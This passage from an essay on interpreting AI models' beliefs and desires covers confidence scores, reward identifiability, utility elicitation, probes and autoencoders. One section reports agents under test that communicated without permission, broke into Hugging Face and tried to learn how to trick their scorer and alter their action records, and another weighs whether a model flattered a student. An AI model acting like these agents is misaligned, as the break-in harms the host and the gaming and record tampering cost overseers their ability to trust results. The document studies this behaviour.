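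To compare the scores, they used a measure called AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. It depends only on the order of the scores, and guessing would give 0.5. These were the averages:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 |

The average token score also rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. A change of scale could explain that rise. But the context also raised the token score's AUROC in all 20 combinations, and applying an increasing function to the scores cannot change AUROC. The context must therefore have changed the order of the answers. The two token scores are not the same measurement in different units, even though they come from the same model and the same answer.

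The difference between stated confidence and the token scores is slightly weaker evidence, since a model may state the same round number for many answers, and these ties can affect AUROC. Equal AUROCs would not have shown that two scores agreed, because different rankings of the answers can separate right ones from wrong ones equally well. Kim and Kang found the same shift in four larger models but did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

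They also gave models correct answers written in two ways. On average, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the standard form of an answer than in the first alternative on the dataset's list. This is a problem for anyone who thinks stated confidence measures credence in a proposition, unless the model didn't know the two names stood for the same thing, just as Jones didn't connect Bank Rate with his mortgage.

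Kim and Kang did not test consistency, but *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, consistency was often better calibrated than stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers that get 0.8 are correct. But good calibration doesn't show that a score is a credence. Keeling and Street note that researchers have pointed out that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person.

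Scores with the same name may measure different things. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), "self-consistency" is the proportion of replies that give the most common answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it is the average confidence stated in the replies that give that answer. Suppose three of four replies to a question answer "Fincher", with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first method gives 0.75 and the second 0.8. If all four replies to another question agree and each states a confidence of 0.6, the first method gives 1 and the second 0.6. The two methods therefore give opposite rankings of the model's confidence in the two answers.

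The 2026 paper reports that a fine-tuning method improved more than one kind of score. On questions like those in training, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for "self-consistency" from 17.62 to 9.67 percentage points. It also raised the AUROC of a token-based score from 0.836 to 0.877. But the token-based score comes from the probabilities of the digits the model might write when stating its confidence. Both scores therefore depend on stated confidence, so the improvement doesn't show that independent techniques have converged on one underlying quantity.

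The various scores are not notational variants, because we can't translate one into another without losing the order of the answers. They can still all be true, just as a man's height and weight are different facts that don't conflict. A model may name Fincher in 95 replies out of 100 and usually state a confidence of 75 per cent. Researchers who report these two figures disagree only if one says that the model's credence is 0.95 and another says that it is 0.75.

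### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Researchers often describe the goal of an AI system with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the system might take. The system behaves optimally if its choices earn the highest possible total reward on average. If we know only how it behaves, we can ask which reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues work out how far different kinds of evidence narrow down the possible reward functions.

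The simplest change that makes no difference is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is called potential shaping. We give each situation s a number h(s) and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and γ is a factor that reduces the value of later rewards.

Suppose a robot travels from its dock through a hallway to the kitchen, where its run ends, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. On one account, it gets 0 for entering the hallway and 10 for reaching the kitchen. On a second account, where h is 4 for the hallway and 0 elsewhere, it gets 4 for entering the hallway and 6 for going on to the kitchen, so the total is still 10. The robot can't gain more by going back and forth, because it loses the 4 when it returns to the dock. Its apparent liking for the hallway on the second account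 is an artefact of how we divided up the reward.

Other changes to the rewards we attribute to a robot leave its predicted choices the same only while its surroundings stay the same. If pressing a button opens a door half the time, a reward of 10 when it opens and 0 when it doesn't has the same average as a reward of 5 either way. But if the door is repaired and opens 90 per cent of the time, the averages become 9 and 5. A robot that could earn 7 by doing something else would then press the button only if the first account were right. Similarly, if a robot may enter only one of three rooms, rewards of 10, 4 and 0 lead to the same choice as rewards of 10, 0 and 4. We can find out which account is right by locking the first room and seeing which of the other two the robot enters.

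Scaling and shaping are therefore like changes of notation. Neither changes how any two routes from the dock to the kitchen compare, and neither would even if we rearranged the building. The other reward functions are rival hypotheses that the behaviour so far doesn't distinguish. They fail the fourth step of the test, since behaviour after a door was repaired or a room locked would support one over another.

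### Reversed goals

These results assume that the system is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They separate an agent's reward function from its planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A rational planner chooses whatever has the highest expected reward, and an anti-rational planner chooses whatever has the lowest.

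If a robot goes to the kitchen, we can say that it values reaching the kitchen at 10 and plans rationally. We can also reverse the sign of all its values, so that reaching the kitchen is worth −10, and say that it always does what it values least. If R is the first set of values, −R is lowest where R is highest, so the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every building. We can't reject the second account for being complicated either, because stating it takes little more than adding two minus signs to the first.

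The two accounts may seem to differ only in notation. Anders Celsius's original thermometer read 0 in boiling water and 100 in freezing water, and anyone who knows this can use it to tell the temperature correctly. Similarly, we can read the reversed rewards as showing how strongly the robot avoids each outcome. If step 1 of the test lists only what the robot does, the accounts are variants, because we can translate either into the other by reversing both the reward and the planner.

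Someone who eats breakfast every morning could like breakfast and plan rationally, or hate breakfast and plan anti-rationally. Both accounts fit the behaviour because the reward function and the planner are reversed together. Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. Such a machine would keep the reward function and discard the human planner, because it is meant to help people get what they want more effectively than they can themselves. If it accepted the second account, it would try to stop the person from eating breakfast. For that purpose the accounts are rivals, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences.

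Interpretationists already have such an assumption in the principle of charity. They will say that if someone always does what she is said to want least, she does not count as wanting it least. Bryan Wilder similarly argues that we can rationalise any behaviour of a language model with bizarre enough beliefs and preferences, so attributing them is useful only relative to some standard of how a rational agent would think and act.

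A realist can reply that a reversed agent is possible. For example, a programmer might store the rewards correctly but accidentally add a minus sign where the program compares them. The machine would then pick the lowest reward, and anyone who read the code would naturally describe it that way. If the code counts as evidence, the two accounts no longer fit the facts equally well.

### Utilities from forced choices

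Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

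From these probabilities, Mazeika and colleagues calculated utilities by assuming that the effect of each outcome varies along a normal curve, as Thurstone assumed for sounds. The gap in average utility between two outcomes is larger for a model that chooses one of them 95 per cent of the time than for a model that chooses it 60 per cent of the time, if the utilities vary equally in both cases. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number, and adding any constant to all the averages, does not change the predicted choices. The method therefore yields an interval scale if the assumption about the normal curve is right. Without that assumption, they note, coherent preferences determine only the order of the utilities.

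A claim such as "the model values its own existence more than a person's" is about order, so its truth does not depend on which admissible scale is used. A claim that the model values one outcome ten times as much as another would require a scale with a meaningful zero, which these choices do not establish.

The models' choices fit a utility function better than one might expect. If a model chose at random, a quarter of its sets of three choices would form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

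The low rate of cycles supports the weaker conclusion that the answers have the structure a utility scale requires. It doesn't establish whether they reflect what the model wants, since someone guessing what a typical aid worker would choose may also give answers without cycles. The choices also depend on beliefs. A model may choose legal rights for AIs because it values those rights or because it expects them to benefit people. As with Nora's job application, a difference in belief can offset a difference in desire, so that the choice is the same.

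The forced-choice format also hides some differences between models. When we combine the results from both orders of the options, a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, as does an indifferent model that answers at random. Combining the orders is sensible because it keeps a habit from looking like a preference, but we can't tell from the resulting utilities which of the two models we have. And because the format rules out "neither", we can't distinguish a model that would decline to choose from one with a real preference.

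Wilder asks a more basic question about whose preferences these are. If a prompt can make a model act as different characters, we might attribute the preferences to the model, to the model with a particular prompt, or to one of the characters. The answers to one set of prompts could be coherent even if no single set of preferences fitted the model's behaviour across all its prompts. Repeating the experiment with different instructions would test this. Kim and Kang's results suggest this is worth doing, since changing the instruction altered the order of their scores far more than moving the word "Answer:" did.

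DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to such attributions in general, arguing that words like "want" and "believe" belong to the psychology of living things and that using them for computers suggests similarities that may not exist. David Chalmers more cautiously proposes speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which explain behaviour without implying a full psychology. If A and B adopted these terms, they would still disagree about the model that praised the essay, since one would say that it quasi-believes the essay is good and the other that it quasi-believes the essay is weak.

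### Testing the two accounts of the essay

To find out whether the model was sincere, as A thinks, or flattering the student, as B thinks, we have to change what would please the reader while leaving the essay alone:

| Who asks about the essay | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The student, who hopes it is good | praise | praise |
| The student, who says he hates it and wants a reason to start again | praise | criticism |
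| An examiner, who wants an accurate mark and doesn't know the author | a high mark | a low mark |

A could still explain a low mark. "Good" might mean good for a first draft when the model talks to a student, and good by university standards when it talks to an examiner. Asking for a mark on the same scale in both conversations would remove this ambiguity. A could also say that the examiner's request led the model to read more carefully and change its mind. If so, telling the model to read carefully in the student's conversation should also lower its opinion. B could likewise explain a high mark, for example by saying that the model supposes examiners like high marks too.

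A attributes to the model a credence of 0.8 that the essay was good, and B attributes a credence of 0.2. These led to the same predictions only because B let the value of accuracy depend on the quality of the essay. So we need a task in which accuracy is worth the same whether or not the essay is good. We might ask the model to predict the grade that an independent examiner has already given the essay, and tell it that only the accuracy of the prediction matters. If a correct prediction is worth 1 to the model, predicting a high grade has an expected utility of 0.8 on A's account and 0.2 on B's. This assumes that the model accepts what we tell it about the task, but A and B can both agree to that assumption before they see the result.

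Kim and Kang found that models that had answered a question wrongly gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence, on average, than another model's wrong answer. Interpreters could disagree about whether the models were favouring their own work or simply agreeing with what they already believed. Kim and Kang suggest that the second explanation may be right, because the effect appeared even though the models weren't told who wrote the answers. This doesn't settle the matter, since a model might recognise its own style.

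A's and B's accounts are therefore rivals rather than notational variants for anyone who wants to know how the model will treat other readers. The single reply does not settle which account is right, but experiments like these could favour one of them.

Both could also be wrong. If the model's marks changed with every detail of the prompt, and the readers' wishes could not explain the changes, we would have no good reason to say that it held either opinion of the essay.

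### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

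The investigators considered whether the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks or to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. Either motive explains why they would look for private files about the tests. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about the scoring program.

The best evidence is that the agents had already found a way to work out the data that each task required as proof of success. If they had wanted only the answer, they could have submitted it. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and would fail them for cheating. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

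OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so this explanation attributes a false belief to the agents. The principle of charity allows this if we can explain why they held that belief. Here, the agents had read the paper that described the tests and inferred from it that the scorer would read a record of their actions.

METR also had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The systems detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. They therefore detected both in at least 86 agents, so these figures hardly separate the two motives. The second category also included agents that may have wanted the records for another purpose. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and warn that the AI systems often adopted the point of view of the agents they were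 studying.

Written reasoning is better evidence of a motive if the writer isn't trying to mislead anyone with it. The agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions, but according to METR they didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. This gives us some reason to take what they wrote at face value, although an agent may not write down everything that influences it.

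The two motives would also lead to different responses when the situation changed. Agents that wanted only answers should have lost interest once they had them, while agents that wanted to understand the scorer should have carried on until they learned how it worked. The agents already had the answers, at least for the data they had to submit, and they carried on. Nobody tested whether they would stop after being shown the scorer's code. That experiment would provide stronger evidence than another count of what they wrote.

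### When interpretations tie

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chat models in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*, which Wilder recommends as an account of how the philosophical ideas might extend to them. On an interpretationist view, what ChatGPT wants depends on which attribution of beliefs and desires best explains its behaviour, and the developer's stated purpose for the model doesn't settle the question.

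An interpretationist can accept two attributions that tie for best if they are notational variants, as she would accept two reward functions that differ only by shaping. If they are not variants, she can follow Byrne and say that it is indeterminate which of the two desires ChatGPT has, though it definitely has any desire that both attributions include. For example, two accounts of the essay might disagree about whether the model wanted to please the student but agree that it wanted to answer him.

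We should be slow to conclude that A and B fit the model's behaviour equally well, because the relevant behaviour includes how the model responds to further training. If A is right, training the model on many accurately marked essays should teach it to recognise a weak one and stop praising it. If B is right, the model can already recognise a weak essay, so this training should make little difference unless it also changes how much the model wants to please. A developer who wants honest feedback for students therefore has a practical reason to find out which account is correct, even if both have predicted every reply so far.

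## Interpretations of AI models drawn from internal states

Anyone with access to a model's network can record its activations while it reads the student's essay and writes its reply. If the activations for good essays differed reliably from those for weak ones, we could check how the model judged this essay without relying on what it wrote. But activations are long lists of numbers, and an interpreter needs a rule for attributing a belief based on them. Two interpreters may choose different rules, so we have to ask again whether they disagree or are only using different scales.

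### Reading a property off the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. To make one for truth, they run the model on sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and record the activations. They then fit a rule that uses only the activations to separate the true sentences from the false ones. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as "true".

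Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activation is h = (2, 1) and the probe's weights are w = (1, 3), the reading is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

Now suppose we plot activations on a graph and rescale the axes, doubling each activation's first number and halving its second. The activation becomes (4, 0.5). To compensate, we halve the first weight and double the second, which gives (0.5, 6). The reading is 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, as before. Every other activation also keeps its reading, because the 2 and the 1/2 cancel in each product, so the two versions of the probe are notational variants.

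Two lists of numbers are at right angles if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. Another probe, v = (3, −1), is at right angles to w, since 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0. When we rescale the axes, v becomes (1.5, −2), and its reading from h is still 5. But w becomes (0.5, 6), and 0.5 × 1.5 + 6 × (−2) = −11.25, so the angle between the probes is now about 138 degrees. This change of axes therefore alters the angle but leaves the readings invariant.

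This matters because researchers often describe a property as a direction in the space of activations. If they find that the directions for truth and politeness are at right angles, they may infer that the model keeps the two apart. But if the network permits changes of axes like ours, the angle depends on the choice of axes. Saying the directions are at right angles is then no more meaningful than saying one day was twice as hot as another, which depends on the choice of temperature scale.

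A probe reads an activation h by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding the results. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a general rule for keeping these readings the same when the axes change. If a matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, we must multiply the probe's weights w by the transpose of A's inverse. They also warn against adding a probe's weights to an activation to change what the model writes. The result depends on which axes we use. Suppose h is (2, 1), w is (1, 3), and we rescale the axes by doubling the first number in each activation and halving the second. Adding w to h gives (3, 4), which becomes (6, 2) on the new axes. If we rescale first and then add the new weights, we get (4.5, 6.5).

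### Which changes of axes a network permits

We can relabel activations in our notes however we like, but Yao and colleagues ask which changes we could build into the network's weights without altering its output. If such a change alters an angle, the angle isn't a property of the function the model computes.

The numbers at the output layer can be changed in many ways without changing the model's probabilities. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises how Park, Choe and Veitch describe this layer. Each token y has its own list of numbers γ(y), and its probability after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). λ(x) is the final activation, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding, so a token's numbers work like a probe's weights. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*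 (2026) explains that we can multiply every γ(y) by any invertible matrix without changing any probability, provided we adjust λ(x) to match. We can also subtract the same list c from every γ(y). This multiplies every token's exp(λ · γ) by the same factor, exp(−λ · c), so the probabilities stay the same.

Ordinary angles between tokens' lists are therefore meaningless in the technical sense. Park, Choe and Veitch respond by changing the rule for calculating angles. In our example, w and v are at right angles again on the new axes if we multiply the first product by 4 and the second by 1/4 before adding, which gives 3 − 3 = 0. Many such rules are possible, so we need a reason to choose one. Park, Choe and Veitch choose a rule that puts concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, at right angles. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and others object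 that nearly right angles are common in spaces with many dimensions and that rescaling the data can produce them. If so, nearly right angles are weak evidence that the model has learned to separate the concepts.

The inner layers of many models permit far fewer changes of coordinates. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and the network normalises the list before each reading, for example by dividing it by its length. The activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have a length of about 2.24. If we double the first number and halve the second, they become (4, 0.5) and (2, 1), with lengths of about 4.03 and 2.24. The network would then divide them by different amounts, and no fixed set of weights in the next layer could correct for this in every activation. Rotations and reflections leave lengths unchanged, and a common change of scale multiplies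 every length by the same factor, which the division removes. This kind of normalisation therefore permits all three, and all three preserve angles. Some models also subtract the average of the numbers before dividing. Adding the same amount to every number then makes no difference to later layers, so only angles measured after the subtraction are invariant.

Angles are again not meaningful inside an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. A head computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying a "query" and a "key" entry by entry and adding, as we did with h and w. We can therefore make any invertible change to the queries and compensate in the keys without affecting the result. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key, which reduces this freedom, but Yao and colleagues show that angles still aren't invariant. They point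 out that a memory-saving method that discards stored keys according to the angles between them could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

A critic may reply that training produces one particular network, so its angles are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that the angles are facts only about those weights and the training that produced them. Researchers would have to find the same angle in other training runs before drawing a more general conclusion. Under the four-step test for notational variants, someone can treat the angle as a fact about the network if they include the actual weights among the facts to preserve, but not if they include only what the model computes.

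### Probes that agree until the data change

Our probes w and v both read 5 from (2, 1), and they agree on every multiple of it. For example, both read 10 from (4, 2) and −5 from (−2, −1). If all the training sentences produced activations on this line, we could not use those data to tell the probes apart. But from (−1, 1), w reads 2 and v reads −4. If a reading above 0 counts as "true", the probes are rival measures of truth, because w classifies this activation as true and v classifies it as false. A change of axes cannot reconcile them, since it leaves every reading unchanged.

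Probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 failed in a similar way. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain that the training data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. Some training on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had presumably learned to detect something that coincides with truth in simple sentences, such as whether the words often occur together.

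Linear probes sometimes cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about what a model represents. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes experiments in which language models read long sequences generated by a random process with hidden states. A model might track how likely each hidden state is, or only how likely each next token is. For a process called Mess3, a linear formula converts either set of probabilities into the other, so a linear probe that can read one can read both. As far as linear probes can show, the two hypotheses are notational variants. For other processes, the hypotheses can predict different results, and probes can then help to choose between them.

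The vocabulary we use can matter even when we know how to translate it. Researchers trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and probed it for the state of the board. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that the results are very different when the squares are described as black and white than when they are described in terms of whose turn it is. If we know who is to move, we can translate "black" into "mine" or "yours", so the two vocabularies are equivalent as descriptions of the board. But no weighted sum can do the translation, because a black piece is mine on one turn and yours on the next. A linear probe may therefore succeed with one vocabulary and fail with the other, so they are not equivalent as descriptions of what it can read.

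### Features and circuits

Researchers use a probe to test for a property they have chosen in advance. To find properties they haven't thought of, they use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers used to start its training. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

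The features in an autoencoder have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible on average. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. They counted a feature as shared if matching by either set gave it the same partner, with an angle of no more than about 46 degrees between the paired weights. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders, each with 131,000 features and trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

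Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. In one autoencoder, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of letters inside longer words, often in foreign languages.

Whether two such lists conflict depends on what we want them to preserve. We can write the activation (2, 1) as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), or as 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1). We can work out either sum from the other, so they are variants of the same description of the activation. If two autoencoders rebuilt every activation perfectly, we could translate between their lists in the same way. But we would have to translate all the active features together, and a simple claim about one feature might become a complicated claim about dozens. The lists conflict if someone claims that each contains the features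 the model really uses. Paulo and Belrose advise against claiming this of any one list, and treat an autoencoder's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

The lists do have something in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable features had little effect individually, but together they reflected structure that recurred across seeds. Autoencoders trained from different seeds divided the same small region of the space in different ways, as our two sums divide the same plane.

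Researchers also try to explain a behaviour by finding the circuit, or part of the network, that produces it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether such explanations are unique, and the answer is that several circuits can explain one behaviour. We can see how from a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It might calculate whether either switch is on and whether both are, then subtract. Or it might calculate whether only the left one is on and whether only the right one is, then add:

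| Switches on | Either, both | Only left, only right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two accounts are variants if the only facts to preserve are the inputs and outputs, but rivals if we add the numbers in between, because we then can't translate either into the other. The "either, both" numbers are the same whether only the left switch or only the right switch is on, and the "only left, only right" numbers are the same whether both switches are on or neither is. Recording the numbers in between would show which circuit the network has.

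A large network might have both circuits, with one able to take over if we removed the other. Two researchers who each found one circuit would be right to say that it can produce the behaviour, but wrong to say that the network needs it.

### Four conditions for a belief

Even a probe that always reads truth correctly may not have found a belief, since the model might never use the information. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

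- Accuracy. It is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence. It gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite verdict when we negate either.
- Uniformity. We can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use. The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

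Herrmann and Levinstein compare measuring a model's beliefs with measurement in decision theory. They doubt that bets would reveal a model's credences, since it can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read a model's activations, alter them and run the same conversation again, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They still borrow from radical interpretation, since their accuracy condition is close to Davidson's principle of charity, but they apply it to one internal representation, whereas Davidson applied charity to a whole interpretation.

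Their doubts about interpreting models from behaviour now seem too strong. They wrote that language models do not engage in long-term planning, but agents can organise an attack on Hugging Face, and behaviour like that gives an interpreter much more evidence than a list of answers.

The conditions work best together. If we test a probe only on settled facts, "true" and "widely believed in the West" pick out almost the same sentences, so we can't determine from its accuracy which of them it reads. Checking whether the model uses the representation may help. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation.

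Coherence resembles the requirement that "at least as long as" be transitive, because both are conditions that something must meet before we can measure it in a certain way. But Herrmann and Levinstein offer no uniqueness theorem. Two representations in the same model could meet all four conditions equally well and still differ on a new sentence.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the conditions to several models, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads especially encouraging and concluded that models can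 have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief.

The moderate coherence is a reason for caution, since a reading that changes when we reword a sentence has the same weakness as token probabilities.

### A log of a model's attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would use the facts about a model's computation to produce a running list of the model's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

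Chalmers points out that the philosopher David Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974. Each entry gives an attitude, its degree, a time and a sentence that expresses the proposition. Unlike Davidson, Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about the subject. But the format is still a way of measuring, since it assigns a number and a sentence to an internal state. Such a log would need its own account of which differences between entries matter. A complete log might also be endless, because someone who believes that p arguably believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes or the most important ones.

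Current methods fall well short of this. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, and they need to know the right answers to train it. Autoencoders mostly find concepts. If "Australia" and "hot" are both active, we can't tell from that alone whether the model judges that Australia is hot. We also need to know which attitude the model has. As Chalmers says, believing that a war has broken out is very different from having it as a goal, and it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

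Researchers have also edited a model's weights so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". If beliefs are aptitudes, as Matthews holds, the edit changed only part of one, and recording the result in a log as a new belief would have overstated the change.

### Belief and acceptance

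Friedman and Duede argue that probes alone can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan her whole case around it. Acceptance guides action, covers many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so a representation of what a model accepts could meet many of the conditions for belief.

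The usual way to separate belief from acceptance is to change the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretability should start from behaviour across many kinds of conversation. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics of a narrow focus on brain circuits have said that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

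This is a good objection to inferring a belief from one probe in one context. It is weaker against probes in general, because researchers can vary the stakes while using the same probe. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour.

### What a probe could tell A and B

We could get internal evidence about the model that praised the essay by training a probe on its internal states, using essays that examiners agree are good or weak. We would check the probe on new subjects and reworded questions, then run it while the model replies to the student. A expects the probe to output "good", and B expects "weak".

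We could then alter the activations to change the reading. If A is right, lowering the reading should turn the praise into criticism, because the model reports what it believes. If B is right, the reading was already low, and the model should praise the essay whether we raise the reading or lower it further.

The probe might also read "good" in the student's conversation and "weak" in the examiner's. The model may have changed its mind, or it may accept that the essay is good for the sake of encouraging the student. To find out which, we could give the model the grade-prediction task during the student's conversation. If it predicts a low grade, acceptance is the better explanation.

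Evidence from a model's internal states can narrow the choice of interpretations because it bears on belief separately from desire. Suppose a probe showed only which of two things a model was more confident of. Even if its readings had no meaningful unit, it could rule out some combinations of credences and utilities, as such a comparison did for Nora. But we would first need reason to think that the probe measures confidence. If it ranked the model's answers differently from the model's stated confidence and choices, its readings would also need interpreting, and we would not have ruled out any interpretations.

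Some interpretations differ in ways that no truth probe could detect. The usual and shadow schemes for "Wilt" give every sentence the same truth value, so researchers who trained a probe on those sentences would use the same labels under either scheme and end up with the same probe. Evidence about what the name refers to would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the model learned the name.
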